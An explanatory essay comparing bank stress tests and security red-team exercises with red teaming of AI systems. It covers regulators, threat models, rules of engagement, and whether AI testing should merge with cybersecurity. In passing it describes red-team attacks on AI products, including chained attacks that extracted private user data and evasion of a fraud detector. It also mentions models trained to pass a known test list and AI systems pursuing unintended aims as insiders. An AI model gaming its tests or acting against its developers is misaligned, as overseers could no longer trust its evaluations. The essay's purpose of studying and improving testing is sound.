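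In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors, which coordinated national supervisors in the EU, published the results of a test of 91 banks, of which only seven failed. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed, but by late November the Irish state, which had guaranteed its banks' debts, needed an €85 billion rescue package. The European supervisors had assumed that no EU government would default, so they counted losses only on government bonds that banks held for trading and ignored the larger amounts that banks meant to keep. They also tested capital but not whether a bank could survive if depositors and lenders withdrew their money, as they began to do in Ireland that autumn. In March 2011 the Irish central bank published a harsher test, for which outside specialists had examined the banks' loans. It found that four banks needed another €24 billion.

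Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Irish banks may have been able to survive the scenarios in their tests, but those scenarios left out what was about to happen. An AI developer that tests every new model against the same list of harmful requests runs a similar risk, because the model may refuse everything on the list and still comply with a request that nobody thought to include. If the list is public, the developer can also train the model to refuse those particular requests.

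### Whether to publish the test

American banks have good reasons to object to the obvious remedy of keeping the test secret and changing it often. The results affect how much capital banks must hold, and for years banks could not see the full models that produced those results. In December 2024 their trade groups sued the Fed, arguing that the way it ran the test violated the law on how agencies make rules. In a joint statement reproduced in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, the groups blamed flawed models and secrecy for needless swings in capital requirements, which they said made credit scarcer and more expensive. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, shared many of these concerns and also complained that banks had no meaningful way to appeal, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), which a bank trade group publishes.

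In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) invited public comment on its stress test models and proposed a permanent process for disclosing them. Fed governor Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, cast the only vote against. In April, when the Fed proposed averaging results over two years, he had warned that such changes could turn the test into an "ossified exercise" that gives "false comfort". According to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*, Barr feared that banks would arrange their balance sheets to pass a known test rather than to withstand a wide range of shocks.

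A supervisor can limit this kind of gaming by testing each bank's balance sheet from before the scenario was published. That does not help much once banks know the model itself, because they can buy assets whose losses the model underestimates, and keep doing so every year. Barr's other concern is that a published test becomes hard to change. Frame and colleagues' explanation of the OFHEO failure supports that concern and does not depend on gaming.

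The OFHEO case also casts some doubt on the idea that outsiders will correct a published model. Anyone could read the whole test in the government's official journal, and well-known economists endorsed it. Banks with money at stake may read a model more carefully, but they have much more reason to report an error that raises their capital requirement than one that lowers it.

In February 2026, the Fed voted to keep banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 while it considered the public's comments. Barr (2026) dissented, arguing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that the tests were already stagnating because the Fed was freezing requirements at outdated levels. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that banks' total capital fell in the 2026 test by the smallest amount since the Fed reformed the system in 2020, but that the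 results changed no buffers.

The Fed approved the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). It will ask for comments every year on its scenarios and on significant changes to its models, and from 2028 it will average each bank's results over two years. *Fed passes stress test reform by six votes to one* (Bao, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the Fed expects yearly swings in capital requirements to fall by about half, with no material change in their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks, and the one that causes the larger loss will count, which should make the test somewhat harder to game.

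Barr again voted against the changes, saying they would significantly weaken the test. According to Bao, Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the Fed should stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. That would make it more like a threat-led test, which has no pass mark.

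Another option is to publish the method and keep changing the scenarios. Similarly, AI testers could explain how they choose and score test questions while keeping the next set private.

### How banks check their models

Banks use models to run stress tests, price loans, detect fraud and decide how much money to set aside for losses. In their rules on model risk, regulators define a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to data to produce "quantitative estimates". In 2011 US regulators issued guidance on managing models, known as SR 11-7, after a crisis in which banks had trusted models that badly underestimated their losses. On 17 April 2026 the Fed and two other regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than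 $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of models makes the bank unsafe.

The guidance centres on "effective challenge", which means critical review of a bank's model by experts with the independence and standing to force changes. An analyst who spots a serious error but cannot delay the model's launch does not provide effective challenge, and neither does an expert who earns a bonus when the launch goes ahead.

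Suppose an American bank builds a model to estimate the chance that a mortgage applicant will default within two years. Reviewers first examine the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. They might ask why the developers left out applicants' other debts, or why they used data only from years when house prices were rising. Reviewers asking such questions about OFHEO's model in 2005 would have noticed that its data ended in 1997 and that it did not use credit scores.

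The reviewers then carry out outcomes analysis, which compares the model's estimates with what happened. If the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2 percent chance of default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently of one another, chance alone would rarely push the number above about 230, so 340 defaults would suggest a problem. Borrowers do not default independently in a recession, so the reviewers would have to work out whether the economy or the model caused the excess. The bank continues these checks while the model is in use, because its customers and the economy will change.

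### Why generative AI does not fit easily

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Simpler forms of AI, such as a program that scores transactions for fraud, remain in scope. A bank should still use its general risk management to decide what controls an excluded system needs. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says the agencies will soon ask for information on how banks use AI. In June they were still planning to do so, according to Quartz (2026).

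The exclusion makes more sense for some parts of validation than for others. This table compares the mortgage model with a generative chatbot that answers customers' questions:

| Validation step | Mortgage model | Chatbot | Does it need a number to check against an outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Experts can block or change the model | Experts can block or change the chatbot | No |
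| Records and responsibilities | The bank lists the model, its uses and its owner | The bank lists the chatbot, its uses and its owner | No |
| Conceptual soundness | Reviewers examine the variables, assumptions and data | Reviewers can question the intended use, but may know little about the training data | Mostly no |
| Outcomes analysis | Reviewers compare predicted defaults with actual ones | Many answers have no later event to compare them with | Yes |
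| Monitoring against a performance limit | An alarm sounds when errors exceed the limit | The bank must first decide what counts as an error | Yes, or a reliable substitute |

The bank could ask staff to score a sample of the chatbot's answers and track the share they consider wrong, but that share would depend on the staff's judgement. Anthropic's crowdworker experiment showed that reviewers can disagree even about whether an attack on a chatbot succeeded. It is much easier to agree on whether a borrower has defaulted on a mortgage. A chatbot's answers also vary, so one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good.

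However, the difficulty depends more on how a bank uses a system than on whether the system is generative. If a bank uses a generative model to extract monthly income from applicants' payslips, staff can compare each figure with the payslip. Outcomes analysis works well there, but SR 26-2 excludes that system as well as the chatbot. An exclusion based on whether the bank can check the output would have been narrower and easier to defend.

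Even if every answer could be checked, back-testing would show only how a model performed on the cases that came up, whereas an attacker looks for unusual cases where it performs badly. Loan applicants can also exploit a scoring formula, but someone attacking a chatbot can try thousands of wordings in an afternoon. The bank would therefore need red teaming alongside validation, as well as a way to reason about failures too rare to appear in a sample.

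The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports removing rules that did not fit large language models but criticizes regulators for not replacing them. It also warns that networks of agents weaken accountability, because one agent's output becomes the next one's input and an error can spread through all of them. This is a fair concern, though the guidance already advises banks to consider how their models interact. The agencies could have extended that advice to agents.

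Others believe examiners can manage with what they have. Harker (2026), who led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* makes a similar case for the existing frameworks on models and outside suppliers, because they lead banks to ask how a model works, how to test and monitor it, who is accountable for it, and how to oversee the supplier. Some examiners have already started to adapt. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that in September 2026 the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for inspecting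 AI.

Harker and the trade group are probably right about governance. A bank does not need a new theory to name the person responsible for a chatbot or to give an independent expert the power to stop it. But examiners also need a way to judge how well the bank tested the chatbot, and the old template is weakest there. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warns against treating AI as "close enough" to a model, a piece of software or an outside service to fit within an existing framework. Bankers who treat a chatbot as just another model could complete all the paperwork without learning much about how it behaves when someone attacks it.

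### The British debate on AI stress tests

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests specific to AI. Its report noted that neither authority ran such tests for cyberattacks or markets, and concluded that they were not doing enough about the risks of AI in finance, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. The committee wanted to find out whether financial firms could withstand a shock caused by AI, not whether an AI model is safe. For example, many firms' trading agents might react to the same news by selling at once.

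Breeden (2026), the deputy governor for financial stability, replied for the Bank on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach and agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable for understanding AI. She said the Bank is already studying how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets, so that its wider stress tests cover a broad range of outcomes. It is also working to include AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests of financial firms, and is developing simulations with foreign counterparts to find out when trading agents might behave as a herd and worsen a market fall.

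Breeden therefore accepted much of the committee's reasoning without promising a separate AI stress test or a date for one. Her caution had some basis, since the Bank had seen no evidence that financial firms were using generative or agentic AI in ways that threatened the whole system. But she expected the risks to increase, perhaps rapidly. A test based only on how firms use AI today could repeat OFHEO's mistake of leaving out loans that the companies it regulated had yet to buy.

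By October, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack or failure, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026). The article's sources said officials feared that AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had thought. In the United States, the Fed and two other regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

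## Whether red teaming has made organisations safer

The case for extending bank-style tests to AI rests on the assumption that they have made organisations safer. For that to be true, red teams must find real weaknesses, organisations must repair them, and real attackers must then succeed less often. There is strong evidence that red teams find weaknesses. The record on repair is patchy, and there is very little evidence about the effect on real attacks.

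### What British tests keep finding

Each year UK regulators publish the main lessons from their CBEST tests. For 2025, the Bank of England (2025) reported on 13 assessments and counted 469 successful attacker tactics, or about 36 per test. A single attack takes many steps, from collecting employees' names to moving between machines, so 469 is not the number of break-ins. The Bank had not matched testers' methods to a standard public catalogue before, so it has no earlier total for comparison. Without the number of failed attempts, a count of successes is also a poor measure of how well firms defended themselves.

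The descriptions of weaknesses are easier to compare over time. The table shows the 2025 findings beside those the Bank of England published in 2023 and 2024.

| Area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Login details in internal files that were easy to reach | Weak passwords, some stored as plain text | Weak passwords, some stored as plain text or in spreadsheets |
| Access | Accounts with more access than they needed | Too few limits on administrators' accounts | Too few limits on administrator and service accounts |
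| Patching and settings | Insecure settings on key templates and certificates | Unpatched, inconsistently configured systems | Unpatched, inconsistently configured systems |
| Network layout | Poorly separated corporate networks | Poor separation, including between development and live systems | Poor separation, including between development and live systems |
| Monitoring | Missing activity logs, or logs kept too briefly | Poorly tuned detection tools that missed data leaving the firm | Poorly tuned detection tools that missed data leaving the firm |

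Some of the Bank's findings had changed by 2025. In 2023 and 2024 it criticised firms for not requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, on critical systems. In 2025 it still recommended the measure but did not list its absence among the weaknesses that testers exploited. In 2024 it also noted that some firms spotted the red team but failed to contain it, and the 2025 list does not include this complaint. Both omissions could reflect progress or just a different choice of what to mention. Firms' scores for their day-to-day threat intelligence work, which they award themselves, rose from among the lowest in 2024 to the highest in 2025.

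The 2024 findings cover only the firms tested in that cycle, and the mix of firms changes, so the table doesn't show whether banks fix what testers find. If a regulator tested 13 firms one year and 13 others with the same initial weaknesses the next, the two annual reports would list the same weaknesses even if the first group had successfully repaired all of theirs.

The choice of scenario also affects what a test finds. The most common scenarios in 2025 involved a compromised supplier, manipulation of staff, or a malicious insider. A tester who plays an insider starts behind the outer defences, and so will find more problems with access rights than with email filters. Testers also get help when they are stuck, so most tests of any firm will produce some findings.

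The recurrence counts against the stronger claim that publishing the lessons protects untested firms. If other firms had acted on the 2023 findings, testers should have had more trouble finding passwords in shared files two years later.

The Bank seems dissatisfied with how firms make repairs. It warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place, and advises firms to check that a repair works and has reduced their exposure. The most useful figure would be the share of old findings that testers can still exploit when they retest a firm. The Bank also strongly encourages firms to change testing companies between tests. This brings in new methods, but makes it harder to tell whether a better result comes from stronger defences or from different testers.

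### Eligible Receiver and the teenagers

Eligible Receiver 97, which the US military ran from 9 to 13 June 1997, probably did more than any other red team exercise to change an institution. A red team from the National Security Agency played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba. It simulated attacks on power grids and emergency telephone lines, but actually broke into military computers. According to the Department of Defense's declassified slides, *Exercise Eligible Receiver 97*, the team changed and removed data and interrupted email, using only commonly available hacking tools. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes a further phase with mock terrorist attacks and a hijacked ship. One of the red team's leaders said afterwards that the team had done about 30 percent of what it could have.

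The exercise exposed a management problem that no scan would have found. Major General John Campbell, who later led the military's network defence, said that nobody had been in charge of defending the Defense Department's networks, according to Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999).

Eight months later, in February 1998, intruders broke into military computers across the country through a well-known vulnerability. The United States was preparing for possible operations against Iraq, and officials feared that the intrusions, code-named Solar Sunrise, were the first stage of a coordinated attack. The FBI traced them to two 16-year-old boys in California. The Defense Department concluded that the episode confirmed the findings of Eligible Receiver, because the department still had no effective warning system and too little ability to detect intruders. The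 exercise had identified these weaknesses, but the department had not fixed them in time.

More visible changes followed. In *Statement of The Honorable John J. Hamre*, the deputy defense secretary told Congress that the Defense Department had set up a 24-hour watch, installed intrusion detection at key points, expanded its emergency response teams and increased red team exercises. In December 1998 the department created a joint task force to direct the defence of its networks, which, after later reorganisations, became part of US Cyber Command.

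Martelle writes that the exercise led directly to the command. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) gives more weight to the real intrusions, which it says confirmed the exercise's findings and underscored the need for a response organisation. This account seems more accurate, given how much was still missing in February 1998. The exercise may have mattered most because it gave officials a diagnosis they could act on once a real attack had frightened them.

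In October 1999 more than 55 people from the task force and other agencies worked through a similar scenario. Burton, an officer on the task force, and Phares, a designer of war games, reported significant progress in coordination between military operators, intelligence agencies and law enforcement. But this was a tabletop exercise that the task force helped to run, and nobody attacked a network. The reported progress suggests that officials had a better idea of whom to call, but not that networks had become harder to break into.

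### Weapons with known holes

Two decades after Eligible Receiver, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed security tests carried out between 2012 and 2017 on weapons under development (*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, 2018). In one test, the team made operators' screens display a message telling them to insert two quarters to continue. In another, two testers got into a weapon system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day.

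Operators often failed to notice the testers. When testers imitated an attack by rebooting one system, its operators suspected nothing because it regularly crashed anyway. Another system's intrusion alarm detected the testers, but people ignored it because it was always red.

The most damaging findings were that known vulnerabilities had not been fixed. In one test, the weapon's developers had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the test team used the same vulnerabilities to take control again. Officials said they had identified a solution but that a contractor's error had kept it from being put in place. In another test, the team exploited 10 vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had reported.

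Some officials dismissed poor results because the testers had received more information and access than an attacker would have. The military's test organisations replied that this help makes up for the testers' lack of time, which is also how bank regulators justify leg-ups. The test organisations have the better argument, especially since one team had only 41 hours with the system it was testing. Officials can still ask how long an attacker would need without the help, and use the answer to decide which problems to fix first, but it doesn't justify ignoring the finding.

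GAO's auditors interviewed nine hand-picked programme offices and warned that each example applied to one system at one date, so the examples do not show how often the military fails to fix flaws in its weapons. Some systems did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not insiders. The tests also do not show that Eligible Receiver achieved nothing, because the department had begun to apply its cybersecurity policies to weapons only a few years before the review.

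In a follow-up audit of what happened to red team findings, the Defense Department's inspector general recommended that US Southern Command rank every unrepaired vulnerability in its red team reports by risk, fix the most dangerous ones immediately and put the rest in a plan with deadlines (DoD OIG, 2020). European banks must do roughly the same after a threat-led test. The inspector general also called for an assessment of how many red teams the department needed and what training and tools they should have. In June 2026 the inspector general still listed four of the audit's recommendations as open, including the one to Southern Command.

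The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reported in 2020 that the department had closed 197 of 656 cybersecurity recommendations, or 30 percent. The other 459 were still open in August of that year, and some dated back to 2011, though the department may have done some work on them. The recommendations came from many kinds of audits, so the figure measures how slowly the department fixes security problems in general, not how often it ignores red teams.

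### The airport red team

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team in 1990, after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. Its four to eight agents travelled to airports and tried to get weapons and fake bombs past security. The FAA's local offices ran tests too, but they put fake bombs in uncluttered bags where an X-ray operator could easily see them, partly out of fairness to the airlines. The red team hid its fake bombs among other objects, as a terrorist might.

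*Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic* (Dzakovic, 2003) is a former red team leader's testimony to the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001. He said that where a local office reported that screeners had caught 90 percent of test objects, his team would find that they caught about 10 percent. In Frankfurt in 1996, screeners missed all 31 of the team's fake bombs.

Dzakovic accused the FAA of suppressing such results to protect the airlines. In 1999, he said, his manager ordered the team to warn local offices a couple of days before each visit. The manager said he wanted to save money, because agents often arrived to find the machines out of service. The next two airports caught everything. Dzakovic then stopped giving warnings, and the detection rates fell back to their usual level. Two airports are a small sample, but this is a rare case in which the same team tested with and without warning.

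The Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, had the Transportation Department's inspector general investigate. The inspector general agreed that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the programme and endangered the public, but found no deliberate cover-up. The red team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence. FAA headquarters received its reports and sent airlines letters of correction, but did not routinely share those letters with the local offices that were supposed to check for improvements. It also did not track whether anyone had fixed the problems.

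Even if the cover-up allegation is wrong, the result was much the same, because the red team's job ended with its report and the offices responsible for follow-up did not always know what needed it. A letter also could not fix the causes. Airlines usually hired the cheapest screening company, and some companies replaced their entire staff several times a year, so retraining the screeners who had failed a test would not have helped for long.

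The FAA acted on some results. The inspector general said the FAA had expected the Frankfurt test to go badly and wanted the figures to persuade Congress to fund better detection machines. Officials also used X-ray images of the fake bombs to train screeners in Frankfurt, and got the German authorities to add more layers of security. They did not tell the red team, which may help explain why Dzakovic believed nothing had happened.

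The September 11 attacks might have succeeded even if the FAA had listened to its red team. Investigators thought most of the hijackers probably carried folding utility knives, which the rules allowed on board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suicide Hijacking Idea Was Ignored*. Screeners who caught every forbidden object might have stopped the Mace or pepper spray but let the knives through. The red team mostly tested how well airports enforced the rules, but the hijackers also took advantage of what the rules allowed.

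### Whether the bugs run out

An organisation that fixes every weakness its red team finds may still not be much safer, because attackers can use others. Security researchers debated a version of this problem in the mid-2000s: whether finding software bugs depletes the supply.

Suppose a program has 50 exploitable bugs and testers find and fix 10. If attackers come across bugs at random, there is a one in five chance that testers have already fixed the next bug an attacker would have found. If the program has 5,000 bugs, fixing 10 reduces that chance to one in 500. If testing is depleting the supply of bugs, people should also find new ones more slowly over time.

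In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Eric Rescorla (2005) examined whether people find bugs in a given program more slowly over time. He could not rule out that the rate stayed constant for long periods, which would mean the supply of bugs was barely shrinking. Announcing each bug might even do harm, because it tells attackers about a hole that many users have not yet patched.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine*. They studied seven and a half years of changes to OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. They separated the bugs present at the start from those introduced by later changes, which matters because new code can add bugs as fast as testers remove them. The rate at which people reported the original bugs fell, but slowly, and the median original bug survived for at least 2.6 years.

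The two results are compatible. Finding bugs seems to deplete them when the code stays the same and careful people keep searching it, but a large bank constantly changes its systems and has a red team test them perhaps once every three years. By Rescorla's reasoning, each test would remove a few of an enormous and growing number of vulnerabilities.

That reasoning is weaker for red teams than for bug hunters, because attackers do not choose at random. GAO's sources said testers look for the easiest or most effective way in, and most criminals presumably do too. Closing the easy routes should therefore hinder attackers more than the number of repairs suggests. A red team can also find causes shared by many vulnerabilities. At the invented bank Lindholt, the decision to check after every reorganisation where alarms go would help catch intruders who used routes the testers never tried. If the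 bank had only redirected one alarm, Rescorla's objection would apply almost in full.

### Why the effect on real attacks is hard to measure

Comparing attacks on tested and untested firms would not show whether red teaming works, because regulators choose the most important firms for testing and criminals are probably drawn to the same ones. Suppose that 20 large banks are tested and suffer 10 serious attacks a year between them, while 200 small firms go untested and suffer 20. The tested banks have five times as many attacks per firm, but they might have suffered even more without testing. Comparing each bank with its own past doesn't isolate the effect of testing either, because a bank that has just done badly in a test usually buys new software and hires staff as well, and attackers change their methods in the meantime.

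Serious breaches are also too rare for a small number of tests, such as CBEST's 13 assessments, to show much about whether testing prevents them. If 5 percent of firms suffered a serious breach each year and testing halved the risk, a researcher would need roughly 900 tested firms and 900 similar untested ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference within a year.

Counting smaller incidents gives more data but can mislead, because better monitoring detects more of them. Hamre told Congress that the number of probes and intrusions the Defense Department could see kept rising as its network monitoring improved. By then it was detecting 80 to 100 events a day, about 10 of which needed detailed investigation. If the department had learned nothing from Eligible Receiver, it would have reported fewer incidents.

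Secrecy makes it even harder to judge whether red teaming has made organisations safer. More than 20 years after Eligible Receiver, the head of its red team was still campaigning for the government to declassify the full story. GAO left out details that could identify particular weapons, and the Bank of England publishes its findings without naming firms. There are good reasons to hide an unfixed vulnerability, but outsiders then cannot check whether the organisation ever fixed it.

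Regulators could learn more without publishing anything dangerous. They already know which firms they have tested, what the testers found and when each firm said it had finished its repairs. From repeat tests, they could report how many previously found weaknesses could still be exploited and how long defenders took to notice each attack. They could also choose at random which of several similar firms to test first, then give all of them the same short exercise a year later, before testing the rest. Comparing the two groups would show whether a test makes a firm better at detecting and stopping the next simulated attack, though not whether real attacks had become rarer.

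## Choosing the attacker: threat models and rules of engagement

A red team can report only on the attacks it tries, and a target that withstands one attack could still fall to another, so the result of a test depends heavily on whom the team imitates. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of a bank that wants to test its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the testers lockpicks and rope. If it worries more about a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the vault, it gives them personnel files and no lockpicks, which would make them look suspicious.

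### Writing a threat model

Security teams record their choice of attacker in a threat model. It should state who the attacker is, what they want, what access they start with, how much time, money and skill they have, and which methods attackers of this kind already use.

These details can lead to very different tests. A ransomware gang may have months to work and money to buy stolen passwords, but it starts outside the network. A resentful system administrator has less money and no accomplices, but already has privileged access to the network.

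Sinha and colleagues explain that security teams model their attackers because red teaming is too expensive to cover everything. A team that knows how its likely attackers behave can look first for the weaknesses they would probably exploit. Testers may also imagine attackers nobody has seen yet, as long as they base the model on evidence and then stick to it.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft's AI red team, 2025) recommends asking what a system can do and where people will use it, then working back from the possible harms to the attacks that could cause them. A reverse stress test of a bank also starts with the harm and works back to its causes. This method directs effort to the products that need it, since the same language model can do far more harm summarising patients' records than helping someone write a story.

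A threat model also determines how testers judge what they find. A detailed description of a bank robbery is probably acceptable from a chatbot for crime novelists, but the same answer from a bank's chatbot would at least embarrass the bank.

### What ATT&CK contributes

Many teams consult ATT&CK, a public catalogue run by the American research organisation MITRE, to find out which methods attackers already use. MITRE (2026) says the catalogue is based on real-world observation. ATT&CK separates tactics, which are the stages of an attack, such as getting into a network, from techniques, which are ways of completing a stage. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for attacks on organisations' networks, and profiles 178 groups of attackers.

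A red team that wants to imitate a particular gang can look up the techniques linked to it in the catalogue and build a test from them. The blue team can use the same list to check which steps it would notice. Because both teams use the same names for techniques, they can compare their records afterwards without arguing about what happened. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) reports that defenders also build detection rules and security controls from the catalogue. It says a MITRE centre is also documenting the methods of insiders and fraudsters, which should interest banks.

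The catalogue's dependence on observation is also its main limitation, because a technique usually enters it only after someone has used it and someone else has noticed. MITRE is catching up with AI. The October release added techniques that target or use AI, along with a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government systems. A companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI models. Bullwinkel and colleagues match their tests to both catalogues where they can. In one test, they played a distressed person talking to a chatbot. They listed this role-play without a catalogue number, which is unsurprising because the catalogues describe adversaries rather than distressed users.

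### What rules of engagement settle

The threat model defines which attacker the testers imitate, and the rules of engagement limit how far they may go. Sinha and colleagues describe the rules as obligations on both sides. The host organisation sets the scope, gives the testers legal protection, says what it wants to learn, and lets them publish after a grace period. The testers keep to the agreed threat model and report their findings responsibly. The two sides also decide in advance who will tell other affected parties about a weakness.

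These terms affect the findings as well as the risks. If the rules exclude the help desk, the testers will not learn whether its staff give out passwords. With a generative model, the number of attempts allowed also matters. If a trick works on average once in every 200 tries, a tester allowed 20 tries has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it work, while one allowed 1,000 will almost certainly see it.

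AI tests often lack such an agreement. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading AI companies often do not protect researchers who test models in good faith, and that researchers often ignore standard disclosure practice. Both problems discourage cooperation. For example, a researcher who fears losing an account will hesitate to report how they broke the rules.

Rules for AI tests should also protect the testers' health. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that testers may have to think like a harasser or a trafficker and then read what the model produces. This can cause "moral injury", the distress that comes from acting against one's own moral code. The rules could let testers refuse topics, take breaks and stop when they need to.

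### The argument for making AI red teaming part of security

Practices like these are part of Sinha and colleagues' case for a merger, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Attackers take the easiest route and do not care whether it runs through an AI model or ordinary software.
2. Most AI products consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and serious weaknesses often arise from how the parts interact.
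3. Red teaming means imitating real adversaries, so a team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, is not doing it properly.
4. Security already has methods, tools, ethical standards and disclosure procedures that AI red teaming lacks, and extending them would be easier and cheaper than starting again.
5. Security has already absorbed the internet, cloud computing and connected devices, so it can absorb AI if AI specialists join its teams.

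Microsoft's experience supports the claims about attackers and software. By October 2024 its AI red team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic methods often worked as well as mathematically optimised attacks, and sometimes better. They also cite a study of 100 web pages suspected of evading an AI system that detects fraudulent sites. The people who made those pages had relied on simple visual changes.

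Some of the weaknesses were outside the models. One AI product for processing video contained an outdated software component that might have let an attacker reach the company's internal systems. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. In another operation, the testers combined several handwritten attacks on different parts of a product and extracted private user data. A team that tested only the model would have missed the outdated component, and might have dismissed the first step of the other operation as unimportant.

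The Microsoft team is also a working example of the merger that Sinha and colleagues want. It grew out of the company's existing red teams, began in 2018 by looking mostly for traditional security weaknesses, and later added harmful content. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues were describing their own team's work, and they do not say how many flaws it found or how many the product teams fixed.

*AI Red Teaming*, a post by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argues that AI red teaming belongs within the testing methods that have improved software for more than four decades, and warns AI evaluators against recreating methods that already exist.

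The claim about institutions is the weakest part of the argument. Sinha and colleagues assert that extending them would be cheaper, but do not compare the costs. Security also has an uneven record of fixing known vulnerabilities. The developers of one weapon had corrected 1 of 20. AI developers could adopt all of security's forms and procedures and still ignore what the testers find.

### What 168 papers can show

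Sinha and colleagues illustrate the gap between the two groups with a review, by largely the same researchers, of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported agreeing on terms before a test, scanning the target, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software. All 99 reported an attack on an AI component, which none of the cyber papers did.

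These figures partly reflect what researchers publish. A paper probably counts as AI red teaming because it attacks an AI model, so 99 out of 99 is unsurprising. Academics also get more credit for a new attack than for describing the contract they signed beforehand, and a paper may omit steps that the researchers took.

Companies' own work is even harder to judge because, as *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) notes, industry teams do not disclose all their methods. The paper compares six exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat, using public reports and news stories. The Microsoft paper does describe scanning, so at least one company performs a stage that the AI papers in the review left out.

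Still, if AI red teams routinely scanned their targets and agreed on terms first, a few of the 99 papers would probably have mentioned it. The review is good evidence that published AI research neglects the system around the model, but weaker evidence about what companies do.

### The case for separate institutions

Others think AI is too different from software for security teams to take over its testing. Peterson (2025) argues in *AI Red Teaming* that AI models can behave unpredictably, absorb biases and respond to subtle manipulation, and that these risks are hard to detect with standard tests. She works in marketing for a company that sells AI security, so she has a commercial interest in the distinction. The Cipher Brief's *Why Generative AI Requires a New Security Testing Strategy* likewise considers traditional red teaming inadequate for AI, and says testing needs a broader range of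 techniques and skills and should cover more kinds of failure.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who do not oppose security methods, give better evidence for this view. A tester can usually reproduce a traditional vulnerability, explain its cause and rate its severity. But when a prompt draws a harmful answer from a model, the tester may not know how often it will do so, why it worked or which other prompts would work. People may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful. A security office that expects a reproducible fault with a clear severity could easily reject a report of such an answer or rank it wrongly, and many of these flaws have no patch.

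Some advocates therefore want separate centres to coordinate reports of AI flaws, and separate bug bounties with their own rules. They also fear that cybersecurity's structures could hold back AI testing if institutions impose them while the technology is still changing quickly.

Sinha and colleagues reply that even if AI and software differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not, because an attacker will use whichever is easier. This is a good reason to test AI and software together, but it does not show that their vulnerabilities are alike, and the same paper describes AI failures as unusually hard to predict and explain. The paper also considers AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. In that case the system itself is the adversary, and the nearest parallel in security is the malicious insider.

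A reasonable compromise would be joint tests with separate procedures for assessing some of the findings. Two separate bodies would struggle with an attack that starts with a prompt and ends in a payments database, because each would see only part of it.

### Harms without an attacker

The argument for a merger is weaker for harm that nobody intends. Sinha and colleagues define red teaming as imitating an adversary, but an honest user can also receive a false, biased or dangerous answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is probably worse than a malicious user getting the same content on purpose. They complain that most AI safety research assumes hostile intent, and their threat model allows the "actor" to be an ordinary user. In one test, they gave an image generator descriptions of office scenes that did not mention anyone's gender. They ran each description 50 times and labelled the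 people in the pictures by hand to look for stereotypes.

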